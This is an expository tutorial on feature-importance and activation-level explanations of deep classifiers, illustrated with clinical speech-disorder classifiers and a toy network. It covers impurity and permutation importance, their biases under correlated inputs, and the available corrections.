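# Feature-importance and activation-level explanations of deep classifiers

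## What does it mean for a classifier to use a signal?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example voice recordings into those of patients and those of healthy speakers (the controls). A deep classifier does this using a neural network with several layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The last layer produces a score, and a threshold on the score determines the class. Training sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps, on examples with known labels, until the scores fit the labels well.

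A network's hidden activations are the numbers its units produce between the input and the score. Despite the name, anyone with a copy of the network can print every activation for every recording, but we lack an account of what the activations stand for. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the insides of neural networks, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

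Which signal a classifier uses matters when someone wants to rely on it. Suppose a classifier separates recordings of people with Parkinson's disease from recordings of controls with 90% accuracy. It may respond to breathiness, which is common in the disease. But if the clinic recorded patients in one room and controls in another, it may instead respond to the hum of the patients' room. Breathiness and hum are both signals, meaning properties of the world or of the recording that a classifier might respond to. The accuracy is 90% in either case, but a classifier that relies on the hum would be useless at another clinic.

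### Explanation from outside and from inside

An investigator can explain a network from outside, without examining its activations, by shuffling, removing or altering part of the input and watching the score, or by dividing one score into contributions from the parts of the input. Explanations from inside involve recording the activations and looking for what they track, or overwriting some of them partway through the computation and letting the rest of the network run. Sharkey and colleagues connect the two styles with different aims: attribution methods were developed to explain why a model made a particular decision, whereas mechanistic interpretability researchers want to know how a model solves a whole class of problems.

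The distinction between outside and inside methods is separate from the distinction between observing and intervening. Altering an input and rerunning the network is an experiment, and it can establish that the output depends on the altered part. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, therefore understate what the traditional outside methods can show when they describe them as focused on correlations between inputs and outputs. Some inside methods, by contrast, are purely correlational. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, changes nothing in the network, and Sawant and Krejčí point out that finding information this way does not explain how the model uses it.

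### What a speech classifier receives

An outside explanation can be no more readable than the classifier's input. For some speech classifiers, each input feature is an acoustic measure whose name a phonetician would recognise. Others receive the activations of a large pretrained network, which have no names.

Among the named measures, jitter and shimmer describe how steadily the vocal folds vibrate. If successive vibrations last T₁, T₂ and so on up to T_N, jitter is the average relative change from one to the next:

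jitter = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ |Tᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ| / Tᵢ

Three vibrations lasting 10.0, 10.1 and 10.0 milliseconds give a jitter of about 1%. Shimmer uses the same formula with the amplitude of each vibration in place of its length. These definitions follow *Reference-free automatic speech severity evaluation using acoustic unit language modelling* (2025); several variants average over more neighbouring vibrations. A voice with high jitter sounds unsteady, and one with high shimmer sounds crackly or hoarse. Researchers have long used both measures to study voice disorders, though *Analysis and Detection of Pathological Voice using Glottal Source Features* (2023) notes that the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association leaves them out of its recommended set for lack of clinical usefulness.

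The harmonic-to-noise ratio (HNR) compares the energy in the regular, pitched part of the voice with the energy in the noise-like part. When the vocal folds close incompletely, air leaks through and adds noise, so a low ratio tends to go with a breathy or raspy voice (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026, *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, glossary). A fan in the room also adds noise. Loudness estimates how intense the sound would seem to a listener, and it depends on both the speaker and their distance from the microphone.

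The remaining measures describe the spectrum, that is, how the energy of the sound spreads over low and high frequencies. Spectral flux is the rate at which the spectrum changes over time. Spectral flatness is the geometric mean of the power spectrum divided by its ordinary mean. White noise, which has equal power at every frequency, scores 1 on the definition in *Fog Computing in Medical Internet-of-Things* (2017), and a sound with its power in a few narrow peaks scores close to 0. (Four bands with powers 16, 1, 1 and 1 have a geometric mean of 2 and an ordinary mean of 4.75, so their flatness is 0.42.)

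Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, compress the shape of the spectrum into a few numbers. To compute them, software cuts the recording into short frames, adds up the power in bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch, takes logarithms, and expresses the resulting curve as a weighted sum of cosine waves. The weights are the coefficients. The first is fairly easy to interpret, since a higher value means relatively more low-frequency energy. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), a study of how language models process speech, interprets the first coefficient this way and notes that the second to fourth have no simple interpretation.

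Laboratories used to compute such measures with different settings, and some fed thousands of them to a classifier at once. *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016) proposed a small standard list, mainly for emotion research. Its extended version, eGeMAPS, has become a default in clinical speech work as well. For eGeMAPS, software tracks 25 descriptors through a recording, including pitch, jitter, shimmer, HNR, loudness, spectral flux, the first four MFCCs and the resonances of the vocal tract (the formants). Spectral flatness is not among them. Statistics such as each descriptor's mean and relative spread then turn a recording of any length into 88 input features. Citing earlier work, Eyben and colleagues warn that in noisy or echoing recordings, measures of pitch and voice quality become less useful relative to measures of spectral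 shape, probably because noise makes pitch and voice quality harder to estimate.

Pretrained speech encoders avoid hand-picked measures. Engineers train a large network on a lot of ordinary speech, and a clinical team later reuses it. Wav2vec 2.0, from Facebook's AI laboratory, was trained on unlabelled speech with stretches hidden, and learned to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. OpenAI's Whisper learned to transcribe speech from recordings paired with text. The clinical team runs its own recordings through the encoder and collects the activations into a vector, the embedding, on which it trains a much smaller classifier. Sheikh, Sahidullah and Kodrasi (2025), in *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders*, rate such embeddings as the best current inputs for detecting disordered speech, but note that the resulting models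 are opaque. Outside explanation alone can't go much further here, because a reader learns almost nothing from being told that the 517th number of an embedding matters most.

### Five questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a classifier "uses breathiness" could be answering any of these:

1. Does breathiness predict the label in the data?
2. Does the output change when the breathiness of the input changes?
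3. Can an investigator read breathiness from the activations?
4. Do the activations that carry breathiness affect the output?
5. Is the breathiness a result of the illness?

Whether a signal predicts the label is a fact about the dataset, independent of any classifier. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) distinguishes whether a signal helps predict the label on its own from whether it still helps once the other signals are known. A doctor with a panel of blood markers might use the first to learn which markers go with a disease, and the second to decide which test to drop. A signal can be predictive in either sense without the other. A noisy copy of a good marker predicts the disease on its own but adds nothing to the original. Conversely, if the label is "yes" when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone helps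 predict the label, but the two together predict it perfectly.

A classifier may ignore a quantity that predicts the label. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on the survey records of 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but included it when they divided credit for the predictions among the inputs. A method that respected the correlations in the data gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs, while a method that broke the correlations gave it none. Chen and colleagues defend the first method for learning about mortality and the second for learning about the model. Only the second bears on whether the model uses body mass index, since changing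 a person's recorded body mass index could not have changed the model's output.

To find out whether the output depends on a signal, then, one has to change the signal. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, write this down formally. A classifier f with input O uses a property M if

P( f(O) | do(M = m₁) ) ≠ P( f(O) | do(M = m₂) )

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" means that the experimenter sets M, instead of picking out cases in which M already had that value. The trouble is that setting one property of a recording usually disturbs others. Adding hum to a recording also makes it louder. A network that responded only to loudness would change its output, and on this definition it would count as using hum. A stricter definition is better suited to explaining networks: a classifier uses a signal if changing what the network holds about that signal, and nothing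 else, changes its output. The strictness has a cost, because few real edits are that clean.

Much of the confusion between the presence and use of information arises with a network's activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties of an internal state. It may carry information about something, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages could exploit, and later stages may actually exploit it. A rat's brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls that plays no part in finding the food. The retina's output contains important information about the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before a simple decoder could extract it. Whether to call a readable but unused state a "representation" is partly a dispute about words. Under Harding's criteria,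 discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a state is a representation only if the system uses the information for its task. Baker and colleagues let the answer vary with the research project.

Su and Zhang prove by small examples that an activation can carry information about a signal that nobody can recover from it, and that a recoverable signal can have no effect on the output. In the first example, M is a number drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the network keeps only M². This preserves the size of M but loses its sign. Because positive and negative values are equally likely, the best guess at M is always zero, just as it would be without the network. In the second example, the network holds two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and outputs the sign of Z. M can be recovered exactly, but changing it never alters the output.

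A failure to read a signal from a classifier's activations is also weaker evidence that the signal is absent than it seems, because the method used to read it may be too simple or the sample too small. In Su and Zhang's study of drone videos, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the observed correlation of 0.08 could not show that the signal was absent.

Clinical studies often infer that a classifier uses a signal because the signal can be read from its activations. Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?*, studied a wav2vec 2.0 model that rates how intelligible people are after treatment for mouth and throat cancer. They correlated its activations with the eGeMAPS descriptors and found average correlations in the last layer of 0.77 for spectral measures, 0.71 for pitch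 and loudness, and 0.65 for voice quality. They concluded that the model "relies more on spectral and prosodic information". The correlations show that the activations track spectral shape closely, which one would expect of nearly any network trained on speech. They don't show that the model relies on this information, because Nguyen and colleagues did not alter anything to test whether the ratings changed.

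Altering a classifier's activations is a more direct test of whether it uses a signal. If removing the activations that carry the signal changes the score, those activations matter to the output. However, they may carry other signals as well, and the effect does not reveal what they were doing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate this last problem with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain immediately stops the bird from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden intervention had disrupted circuits further along, so its effect overstated what the region itself contributes. An effect can also understate a part's importance. When researchers switch off some components of a language model, later components can partly make up the loss, which would make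 the missing components look less important than they are.

A network may use shimmer to detect depression even if the shimmer comes from something else. Menne and colleagues compared the speech of depressed patients and controls telling a negative story at two German clinics. The patients had higher jitter and shimmer than the controls in Aachen but lower in Oldenburg, a reversal that the researchers attribute to recording conditions. A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. To recognise one, an investigator needs information from outside the network, such as who recorded whom, where, and with what microphone.

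### A toy network with a known answer

Explanation methods are hard to check on a real classifier because nobody knows the true answers to these questions in advance. A network small enough to write out in full avoids this problem. Its dataset has recordings from 50 patients and 50 controls, and each recording is marked for the presence or absence of two signals, room hum (N) and breathiness (B).

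| Recording has | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hum and breathiness | 36 | 1 |
| Hum only | 9 | 4 |
| Breathiness only | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 36 |

The network itself takes five lines:

- N = 1 if the recording has room hum, otherwise 0
- B = 1 if the voice is breathy, otherwise 0
- hidden unit u = N
- hidden unit v = B
- score = 4u + 0v − 2, and a positive score means "patient"

A recording with hum scores 2 and one without hum scores −2. Hum is present in 45 of the 50 patient recordings and absent from 45 of the 50 control recordings, so the network classifies 90 of the 100 recordings correctly.

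Breathiness also predicts the label. It occurs in 40 patients and 10 controls, and a rule that called only breathy speakers patients would be right 80 times. Breathiness also adds information to hum, since 36 of the 37 recordings with both signals come from patients, against 9 of the 13 with hum alone. But once hum is known, breathiness never changes which class is more likely, so no rule based on both signals could get more than 90 of these recordings right.

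Hum and breathiness are independent within each group but correlated across the whole dataset, where 37 of the 50 recordings with hum are breathy, compared with 13 of the 50 without. Unit v encodes breathiness perfectly, but the zero in the last line prevents v from affecting the score, so the network uses hum but not breathiness.

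## What do impurity scores measure?

An impurity score measures how much an input feature helps a decision tree separate the classes. The tree classifies a recording through a series of nodes, each of which checks whether one input feature exceeds a threshold, for example whether jitter exceeds 1%. The result determines the next node. The path ends at a leaf, where the recording receives the most common class among the training recordings that reached that leaf. A random forest combines the outputs of many trees, often hundreds. To make the trees differ, the software grows each one on a random sample of the training recordings and usually considers only a random subset of the input features at each node.

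### Computing the score

Impurity is the degree to which the labels at a node are mixed. The most common version for classification is the Gini impurity. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, give the general formula, in which pⱼ is the share of the node's recordings that belong to class j:

Gini = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

For two classes, Gini impurity equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of recordings at a node that come from patients. It is 0 when all the recordings have the same label and 0.5 when half come from patients and half from controls.

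To grow a tree, the software tries every threshold on every input feature on offer and keeps the split that lowers impurity most. If a node t holds n_t recordings and sends n_L of them left and n_R right, the reduction is

Δ(t) = Gini(t) − (n_L / n_t) × Gini(left) − (n_R / n_t) × Gini(right)

The toy dataset has 50 patients and 50 controls, so its impurity before any split is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Splitting on hum puts 45 patients and 5 controls on one side and 5 patients and 45 controls on the other. Each side has an impurity of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the split reduces impurity by 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32.

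The impurity importance of input feature k adds up the reductions at all the nodes that split on k, weights each by the share of the tree's n recordings that reach the node, and averages over the trees:

MDI(k) = average over trees of Σ (n_t / n) × Δ(t)

MDI stands for mean decrease in impurity, which many authors call "Gini importance". Researchers often rescale the scores to add up to 1. Computing the scores takes almost no extra computation, since the software has already calculated every reduction in impurity while growing the trees. Most random forest packages report them by default.

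### Credit for noise

An input feature with many distinct values can be split at many thresholds, and one of them may separate the classes well by luck. Suppose two patients and two controls are randomly assigned identification numbers from 1 to 4. A tree can split the numbers in three places. In a third of the possible orderings, the middle split separates the classes perfectly and reduces impurity by 0.5. In the rest, the best split reduces it by 0.167, so the average is 0.278. A random yes/no input that divides the four people into pairs allows one split, with an average reduction of 0.167. The tree will therefore tend to split on the number, even though neither input is related to the label.

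This happens in real data too. In *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger number. The passenger number ranked third of the four by impurity importance, even after he shuffled the numbers at random. Permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when one input feature is shuffled, did not inflate the passenger number's importance.

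*Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that if no input is related to the label, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous input instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows. The paper also analyzes the outcome Y = X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z is either −1 or +1, and all three terms are independent with a variance of 1. X and Z are equally influential, but in large samples X gets 2/3 of the importance and Z gets 1/3. This is because a tree can split on Z only once along any path, but can keep splitting on X until every leaf is pure. The later splits fit the noise and add to X's importance.

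The distortion can give an important input a low rank. Li and Melikechi predicted 18-month survival in 306 people with bladder cancer from age, cancer stage, and 423 measurements of microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes). Stage is an established predictor of survival, but it has only three levels, and its median rank over 50 runs was 36th out of 425. They then added a random number to each patient's stage, too small to confuse the levels but enough to create as many thresholds as the other inputs have, and stage rose to a median rank of first. This change spreads the credit for noise more evenly but doesn't remove it. In the example with X and Z, each input ends up with half of a total that still includes the noise.

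A speech study would have the same problem if it trained a forest on the 88 eGeMAPS features and the clinic where each recording was made. The impurity scores would tend to understate the clinic's importance, which matters if the clinic is the suspected shortcut. Leaving out categorical inputs doesn't make the scores trustworthy either. Another of Li and Melikechi's results implies that if the 88 features were continuous, statistically interchangeable and unrelated to the diagnosis, each would receive 1/88 of the rescaled importance on average. The scores would still add up to 1, and one feature would still rank first despite being unrelated to the diagnosis.

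### Deep trees and out-of-bag corrections

Splitting a node can never raise the weighted impurity, so every further split adds to some input's score or leaves it unchanged. Chance gains therefore accumulate as a tree grows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a limit on the total importance that irrelevant inputs can be expected to collect. With n cases, p inputs, trees at most d levels deep and at least m cases in every leaf, the expected total is at most a constant times

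d × log(np) / m

Deep trees with small leaves thus have the loosest limit. They are also the usual choice, because averaging over many trees keeps the noise in each from harming a forest's predictions much. Averaging does not protect the importance scores in the same way, because chance reductions in impurity are all positive and cannot cancel out.

Li and colleagues traced the bias to a double use of the data by rewriting the score. For each recording, f_k is the sum of the changes in the share of patients at the splits on input k along the recording's path down a tree. If y is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, the impurity importance of input k for that tree is the average of f_k × y over the training recordings. In a toy tree with one split on hum, the share of patients rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for recordings with hum and falls to 0.1 for the others, so f_k is +0.4 or −0.4. Of the 50 patients,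 45 have hum and 5 do not, so the average over all 100 recordings is (45 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.16. Controls, counted the same way, contribute another 0.16, which gives the 0.32 found earlier.

The standard score measures how well f_k matches the labels on the same training recordings that determine f_k. MDI-oob, the correction Li and colleagues propose, instead takes the average over the out-of-bag recordings, which the tree's random sample left out. If a split only fitted noise, f_k is unrelated to the labels of these recordings, and the products average to about zero.

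To test the correction, Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with 50 independent inputs. The first input had 2 possible values, the second had 3, and so on up to 51. Five of the first ten inputs influenced the label. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen relevant input scored higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, averaged over 40 repetitions. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Deep trees (leaves of 1 or more) | Shallow trees (leaves of 100 or more) |
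|---|---|---|
| Standard MDI | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recomputed on out-of-bag cases | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| MDI-oob | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The standard score did much worse than guessing with deep trees, because most of the irrelevant inputs had more values than the relevant ones. Simply recomputing each node's impurity reduction on the out-of-bag cases hardly helped, since those reductions cannot be negative either.

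Loecher's second paper on the subject, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), shows that MDI-oob and a rival correction are special cases of one formula. The formula combines the impurities of the training and out-of-bag cases and adds a penalty when the class shares in the two differ. In a close copy of the simulation, the standard score achieved 0.10 and the best version of the formula 0.92. I would not read too much into the 0.92, because Loecher had already found that this version's scores depend on the number of categories even when no input matters, and the relevant inputs in the simulation always had few categories.

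### What the score estimates

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) shows what impurity importance estimates in one favourable case. The inputs must be independent, and the outcome must be a number equal to a sum of separate effects, one per input, plus noise. If the trees stop growing while their leaves still hold many cases, the importance of each input approaches the variance that its own effect contributes to the outcome. For example, if Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + noise and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the importances approach 9/12 and 1/12, so X₁ gets 90% of the total. In fully grown trees, the scores also include the variance of the noise, and Scornet advises against using scores from such trees.

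Outside this case, the score has no definite value to estimate if the inputs are correlated or multiply each other's effects. When they multiply each other's effects, two trees that divide up the data identically can give different importances, depending on which input they split on first. Scornet adds that the result does not carry over easily to classification, because it depends on adding up separate effects. A forest that diagnoses patients from acoustic measures is a classifier with correlated inputs, so this theory does not establish what its impurity scores estimate.

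### Where a network's impurity scores come from

A neural network has no splits, so it has no impurity scores. Any impurity scores in a study of a deep classifier describe a separate tree or forest. What they show about the network depends on what the tree or forest received as input and what it was trained to predict.

Researchers may train a forest on hand-made measurements, such as jitter and loudness, to predict the diagnosis. The scores then describe how that forest separated patients from controls, and the network plays no part in calculating them. Such a forest can still be useful as a warning. If a measure of background noise ranks near the top and the forest does well on new recordings, the dataset probably contains a shortcut that the network could have learned, though the scores don't show whether it did.

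A forest can also take a network's embeddings as its input. If a clinic uses the encoder and the forest together, the forest is the last stage of the classifier, so its scores describe part of the system in use. If no tree splits on a dimension of the embedding, that dimension has no direct effect on the diagnosis. But the dimensions are unlabeled, so the scores don't explain the encoder. A ranking of wav2vec 2.0 dimensions is also specific to one forest, since a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings could rely on different dimensions.

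The remaining option is a surrogate forest, which learns to predict the network's outputs instead of the diagnoses, so its scores depend on the network's behaviour. High agreement between the surrogate and the network on new recordings shows that the surrogate's inputs are enough to reproduce the network's decisions on recordings of that kind. It doesn't show that the network uses those inputs, because the network could be using others that are correlated with them.

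### The toy network's scores

The toy network uses hum and ignores breathiness, so a score that measured use would give breathiness zero. Consider a forest of one-split trees, each offered either hum or breathiness at random. When the forest learns from the diagnoses, a split on hum lowers impurity by 0.32, as calculated above. A split on breathiness puts 40 patients and 10 controls on one side and 10 patients and 40 controls on the other, so impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a reduction of 0.18. Breathiness therefore receives 0.18 / (0.32 + 0.18), or 36% of the importance. That score describes the dataset reasonably well, but the network had no influence on the score.

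A surrogate forest learns from the network's outputs, which are "patient" for the 50 recordings with hum and "control" for the other 50. Splitting on hum now reduces the impurity by 0.50, to zero. Of the 50 breathy recordings, 37 have hum, so each side of a split on breathiness has an impurity of 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.385, a reduction of 0.115. Breathiness still receives about 19% of the importance.

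The result changes if every node can choose between both signals and the trees may grow a second level:

| Forest learns from | Signals offered to each node | Reduction from hum | Reduction from breathiness | Breathiness's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | One, at random (one split) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 36% |
| Network's outputs | One, at random (one split) | 0.50 | 0.115 | 19% |
| Diagnoses | Both (two levels) | 0.32 | 0.03 | 9% |
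| Network's outputs | Both (two levels) | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |

When both signals are available, the surrogate splits on hum, which leaves nothing to separate, so breathiness correctly scores zero. The network is the same in both surrogate rows, so the difference between 19% and 0% comes entirely from the forest's settings. The 9% in the third row comes from splits that make the leaves purer but don't change how the forest classifies any recording.

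Giving the surrogate both breathiness and hum works only if the researchers thought to measure hum, which they may not have done for a network that receives raw audio. A toy surrogate that receives only breathiness agrees with the network on 74 of the 100 recordings and gives breathiness 100% of the importance.

Out-of-bag corrections would not help here, because hum and breathiness are correlated across the whole dataset, including the left-out recordings. Li and colleagues tested MDI-oob on data without this problem. The inputs in their simulation were independent, and in their test on genomic data they shuffled the irrelevant inputs to break any correlation with the relevant ones.

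## What does permutation importance measure?

Permutation importance is the rise in a fixed model's error when an investigator shuffles one input feature across cases. Suppose a trained classifier receives jitter and loudness for each of 100 recordings. The investigator randomly reassigns the 100 jitter values among the recordings, keeps loudness and the diagnoses unchanged, and reruns the classifier. The jitter values still have the same average and spread, but they are no longer related to the diagnoses. If the error rate rises from 10% to 25%, some of the classifier's accuracy depended on jitter. The procedure works on any model that has inputs and an error rate, so investigators can apply it directly to a neural network without a surrogate forest.

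### From forests to any model

Breiman (2001) introduced permutation importance for forests in *Random Forests*. After growing each tree, his program shuffled one input among the out-of-bag cases, ran them down the tree and stored the predictions. Once the forest was complete, it compared the majority prediction for each case with the true class and reported the percentage increase in the error rate. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A forest trained on only that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16.

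In Breiman's diabetes example, shuffling ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second, but adding variable 8 to a forest that already had variable 2 reduced the error only from 29.7% to 29.4%. Adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to overlap between variables 2 and 8. If two inputs are identical, a forest splits on each about equally often, so shuffling either one increases the error by the same amount, even though the forest needs only one of them.

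Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the measure to any model f and called it model reliance:

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Here e_orig is the model's expected error on ordinary cases, and e_switch is its expected error when the input of interest comes from a different, independently drawn case. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error. The difference e_switch − e_orig is the usual permutation importance. A single shuffle gives a slightly different answer each time, so Fisher and colleagues estimate e_switch by pairing every case with the input value of every other case:

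e_switch ≈ (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ L(yⱼ, f(x₁ᵢ, x₂ⱼ))

L is the error on one case, x₁ is the input of interest, and x₂ stands for all the other inputs.

In the toy network, shuffling hum gives every recording a 50% chance of having a hum value of 1, whatever the diagnosis. The network's accuracy then falls from 90% to 50% on average, so hum has a permutation importance of 40 percentage points and a model reliance of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Shuffling breathiness changes unit v, but v has a weight of zero, so every score stays the same. Breathiness therefore has an importance of 0 and a reliance of 1. Both results are correct, even though the two signals are correlated and breathiness predicts the diagnosis.

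### A score for one model

The labels and the mix of cases come from the data, but the model's weights determine how its output responds to the shuffled values. A different network trained on the same 100 recordings might compute 4v − 2 and ignore hum. Its accuracy would be 80%. Shuffling breathiness would lower that to 50% and shuffling hum would change nothing, the reverse of the first network's importances.

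A feature can have zero importance even if the network uses it, because the method counts errors rather than changes in output. If the toy network computed 4u + v − 2, breathiness would raise the output from 2 to 3 in recordings with hum and from −2 to −1 in the others. No recording would change class, so breathiness would still have zero importance. An error measure that depends on the size of the output would detect the change.

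Permutation importance also depends on which recordings are used to compute it. Breiman used out-of-bag cases. Fisher and colleagues prove that the training data can also be used if the class of models is simple enough for the sample size. A deep network can memorise its training set, so held-out recordings are safer.

### Correlated inputs and extrapolation

For a linear model, correlation between inputs does no harm. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that if least squares gives input j the coefficient β̂ⱼ, its expected importance, summed over the training cases, is

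2 × β̂ⱼ² × Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

Shuffling a feature in a least-squares model changes each prediction by β̂ⱼ times the difference between two values from the same column. The expected square of that difference is twice the column's variance. The other terms in the increase in squared error average to zero because the residuals are uncorrelated with the feature, so the expected importance is 2β̂ⱼ²Var(xⱼ). With a coefficient of 1 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is 2 × 1/12, or about 0.167 per case. Once the coefficients are fixed, correlations between features make no difference, because the importance depends only on the feature's coefficient and variance.

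Models more flexible than a linear one can rank correlated inputs higher than their coefficients warrant. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the last four had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units on 2,000 cases. When all the inputs were independent, all three models gave the same ranking, which matched the coefficients. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the forest and the neural network ranked the correlated pair above the three other inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above the input with a coefficient of 1.2.

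They attribute this to extrapolation. If two inputs nearly always rise and fall together, the training data contain no cases with a high value of one and a low value of the other, but shuffling one input creates many. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model receives both sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. Speech measures have the same problem. The eGeMAPS set includes both the 20th and the 80th percentile of a speaker's pitch, and shuffling either one gives some recordings a 20th percentile above their 80th.

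In a smaller simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, each tree used its prediction from one end of the data or the other, so the forest also responded to x₂, which inflated x₂'s importance. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, and their predictions differed much more from network to network in the empty corners than near the data.

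The result for neural networks is less firm than the one for forests. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-input test with other software and a network that explained about 99% of the variance in new data. The forest's scores for the correlated pair were again inflated, but the network's scores stayed close to those of the linear model. Some networks evidently extrapolate worse than others, and we can't tell which from their accuracy on real cases.

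The toy dataset can show why accuracy doesn't help. Suppose two microphones record every session, and the dataset has a hum column for each, N₁ and N₂, which always agree. Consider two networks:

- score = 4N₁ − 2
- score = 2N₁ + 2N₂ − 2

The networks give identical scores to every real recording. Shuffling N₁ lowers the accuracy of the 4N₁ − 2 network by 40 points, while shuffling N₂ has no effect on it. The network that adds both columns loses 20 points when either one is shuffled. The results differ only because shuffling creates recordings with hum at one microphone and not at the other, which never occur in reality. With three microphones and a network that takes a majority vote, shuffling any one column would not lower accuracy, because the other two would outvote it. All three columns would score zero even though the network uses only hum. Shuffling all three together would again lower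 accuracy by 40 points. Hooker and Mentch recommend such joint tests, followed by retraining, as the most reliable check they know of.

An inflated score can therefore correctly describe how a model responds to impossible inputs, yet mislead anyone who wants to know how the model treats patients. Whether such a score is useful also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, point out that a geneticist may welcome high scores for a cluster of correlated markers, because the cluster helps to locate the variant that matters.

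### What the remedies measure instead

Most remedies avoid impossible cases by measuring a different quantity. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the inputs correlated with it. A recording with high shimmer would receive a jitter value from another recording with high shimmer, so the score would measure what jitter adds once shimmer is known.

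Researchers can also delete the input, or shuffle it before training, and train a new model, which never has to make predictions for strange cases. Fisher and colleagues call the result algorithm reliance because it compares two models rather than measuring how much either one relies on the input. The new model may find a substitute that the original ignored.

In the toy network, the three procedures give different scores for hum:

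| Procedure | Accuracy afterwards | Importance of hum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle hum across all recordings | 50% | 40 points | This network's dependence on hum |
| Shuffle hum among recordings with the same breathiness | 64.4% | 25.6 points | This network's dependence on what hum adds to breathiness |
| Remove hum and retrain | 80% | 10 points | How well a new network does without hum |

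Breathiness scores zero in every row. The 40-point score is the relevant one for someone who needs to know whether the network in the clinic responds to the room. The 10-point score could lead them to conclude that hum hardly matters, although it is the only information the network uses.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, analyze a linear model whose inputs have a variance of 1. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, conditional permutation gives each a score proportional to β²(1 − ρ²), where β is the input's coefficient, so the score shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1. At a correlation of 0.9, two inputs with coefficients of 1 each score 0.19 on this scale, while an independent input with a coefficient of only 0.5 scores 0.25. Hooker and Mentch show that for linear models, retraining shrinks the scores in the same way.

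The amount of conditioning is adjustable. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) treat the threshold in the conditional procedure as a setting that moves the score towards an input's unique contribution or back towards ordinary permutation importance. Two studies with different thresholds may therefore measure different quantities under the same name.

Borgonovo and colleagues offer a more careful way to restrict the shuffle. They convert each input to a scale on which it follows a normal distribution, predict it from the other inputs, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They then add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. In the ten-input test, the correct score for each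 correlated input falls from 0.167 to 0.033 under this definition. The scores from the linear model and the neural network were close to 0.033, while those from the forest varied more.

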